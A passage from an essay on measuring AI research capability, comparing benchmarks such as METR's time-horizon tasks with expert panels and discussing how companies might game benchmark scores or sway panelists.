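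Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can mark, and real work often can't be marked that way. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when someone assesses the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. The rate for autonomous agents was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing some of the code that serves models to users. By comparison, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 80 per cent in the spring on METR's tasks of about three hours. The gap is large, although the models and tasks differ and OpenAI is reporting on itself.

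Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart and Epoch's index greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing. However, agents at OpenAI doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so real-world performance is also improving. Naam's argument doesn't quite support expert panels either, because he wants people to look at data from inside companies, which would be another measurement. But companies decide what to release, and Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI. While the evidence is this patchy, someone has to judge how much weight to give a benchmark score, a company's internal figures and a failed project.

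METR's new tasks suggest that expert judgement is hardest to replace in assessing open-ended work. No program could decide whether an AI-designed evaluation was useful, so METR's own researchers decided. An index could reasonably take its mathematics and coding scores from benchmarks and use its panel only for autonomy, judgement and performance in real use.

### Repeating headlines and aiming at the index

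All this assumes that experts add their own judgement. They may instead raise their scores whenever they read that a model scored 99 per cent on a test, in which case the index only repeats published results, later and at greater expense. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), gives some reassurance. It asked experts and superforecasters how hypothetical test results would change their estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median estimate would rise to 20.5 per cent among experts and 18 per cent among superforecasters. If it outperformed them on the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, neither group would change its estimate much, because many already expected AI to master that benchmark by 2027. So experts do discount results they expected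 when asked directly, though they may be less careful in the week of a spectacular release.

A publisher can test how much benchmark results affect its panel's scores by sending every member the same evidence but including the results for only a randomly chosen half. If seeing the results raises scores by 0.15, for example, the publisher should tell readers.

A well-known measure also tends to become less useful once people aim to improve their results on it, which is called *Goodhart's law* after the economist Charles Goodhart. This can happen even if nobody cheats. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's set then had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of the tasks involved cybersecurity or training AI models, and AI companies were already working on these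 skills for commercial reasons. A company's models could therefore score higher without improving equally at other long tasks. METR has since introduced larger task sets, which should make this harder.

Developers would find it harder to train a model for an expert panel than for a benchmark, but they could more easily influence the panel's judgment. A company that wants a high reading before a share sale could give panelists early access and a polished demonstration in the weeks before a wave. One that fears regulation could withhold its best system until the wave is over. If the level descriptions were detailed, developers would know exactly what to demonstrate, and on a panel of ten, impressing two people near the median could be enough to raise the reading. A publisher can make this less worthwhile by keeping some of the tasks it shows the panel secret, and by asking panelists to declare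 any private demonstration, early access or payment from a company since the last wave.
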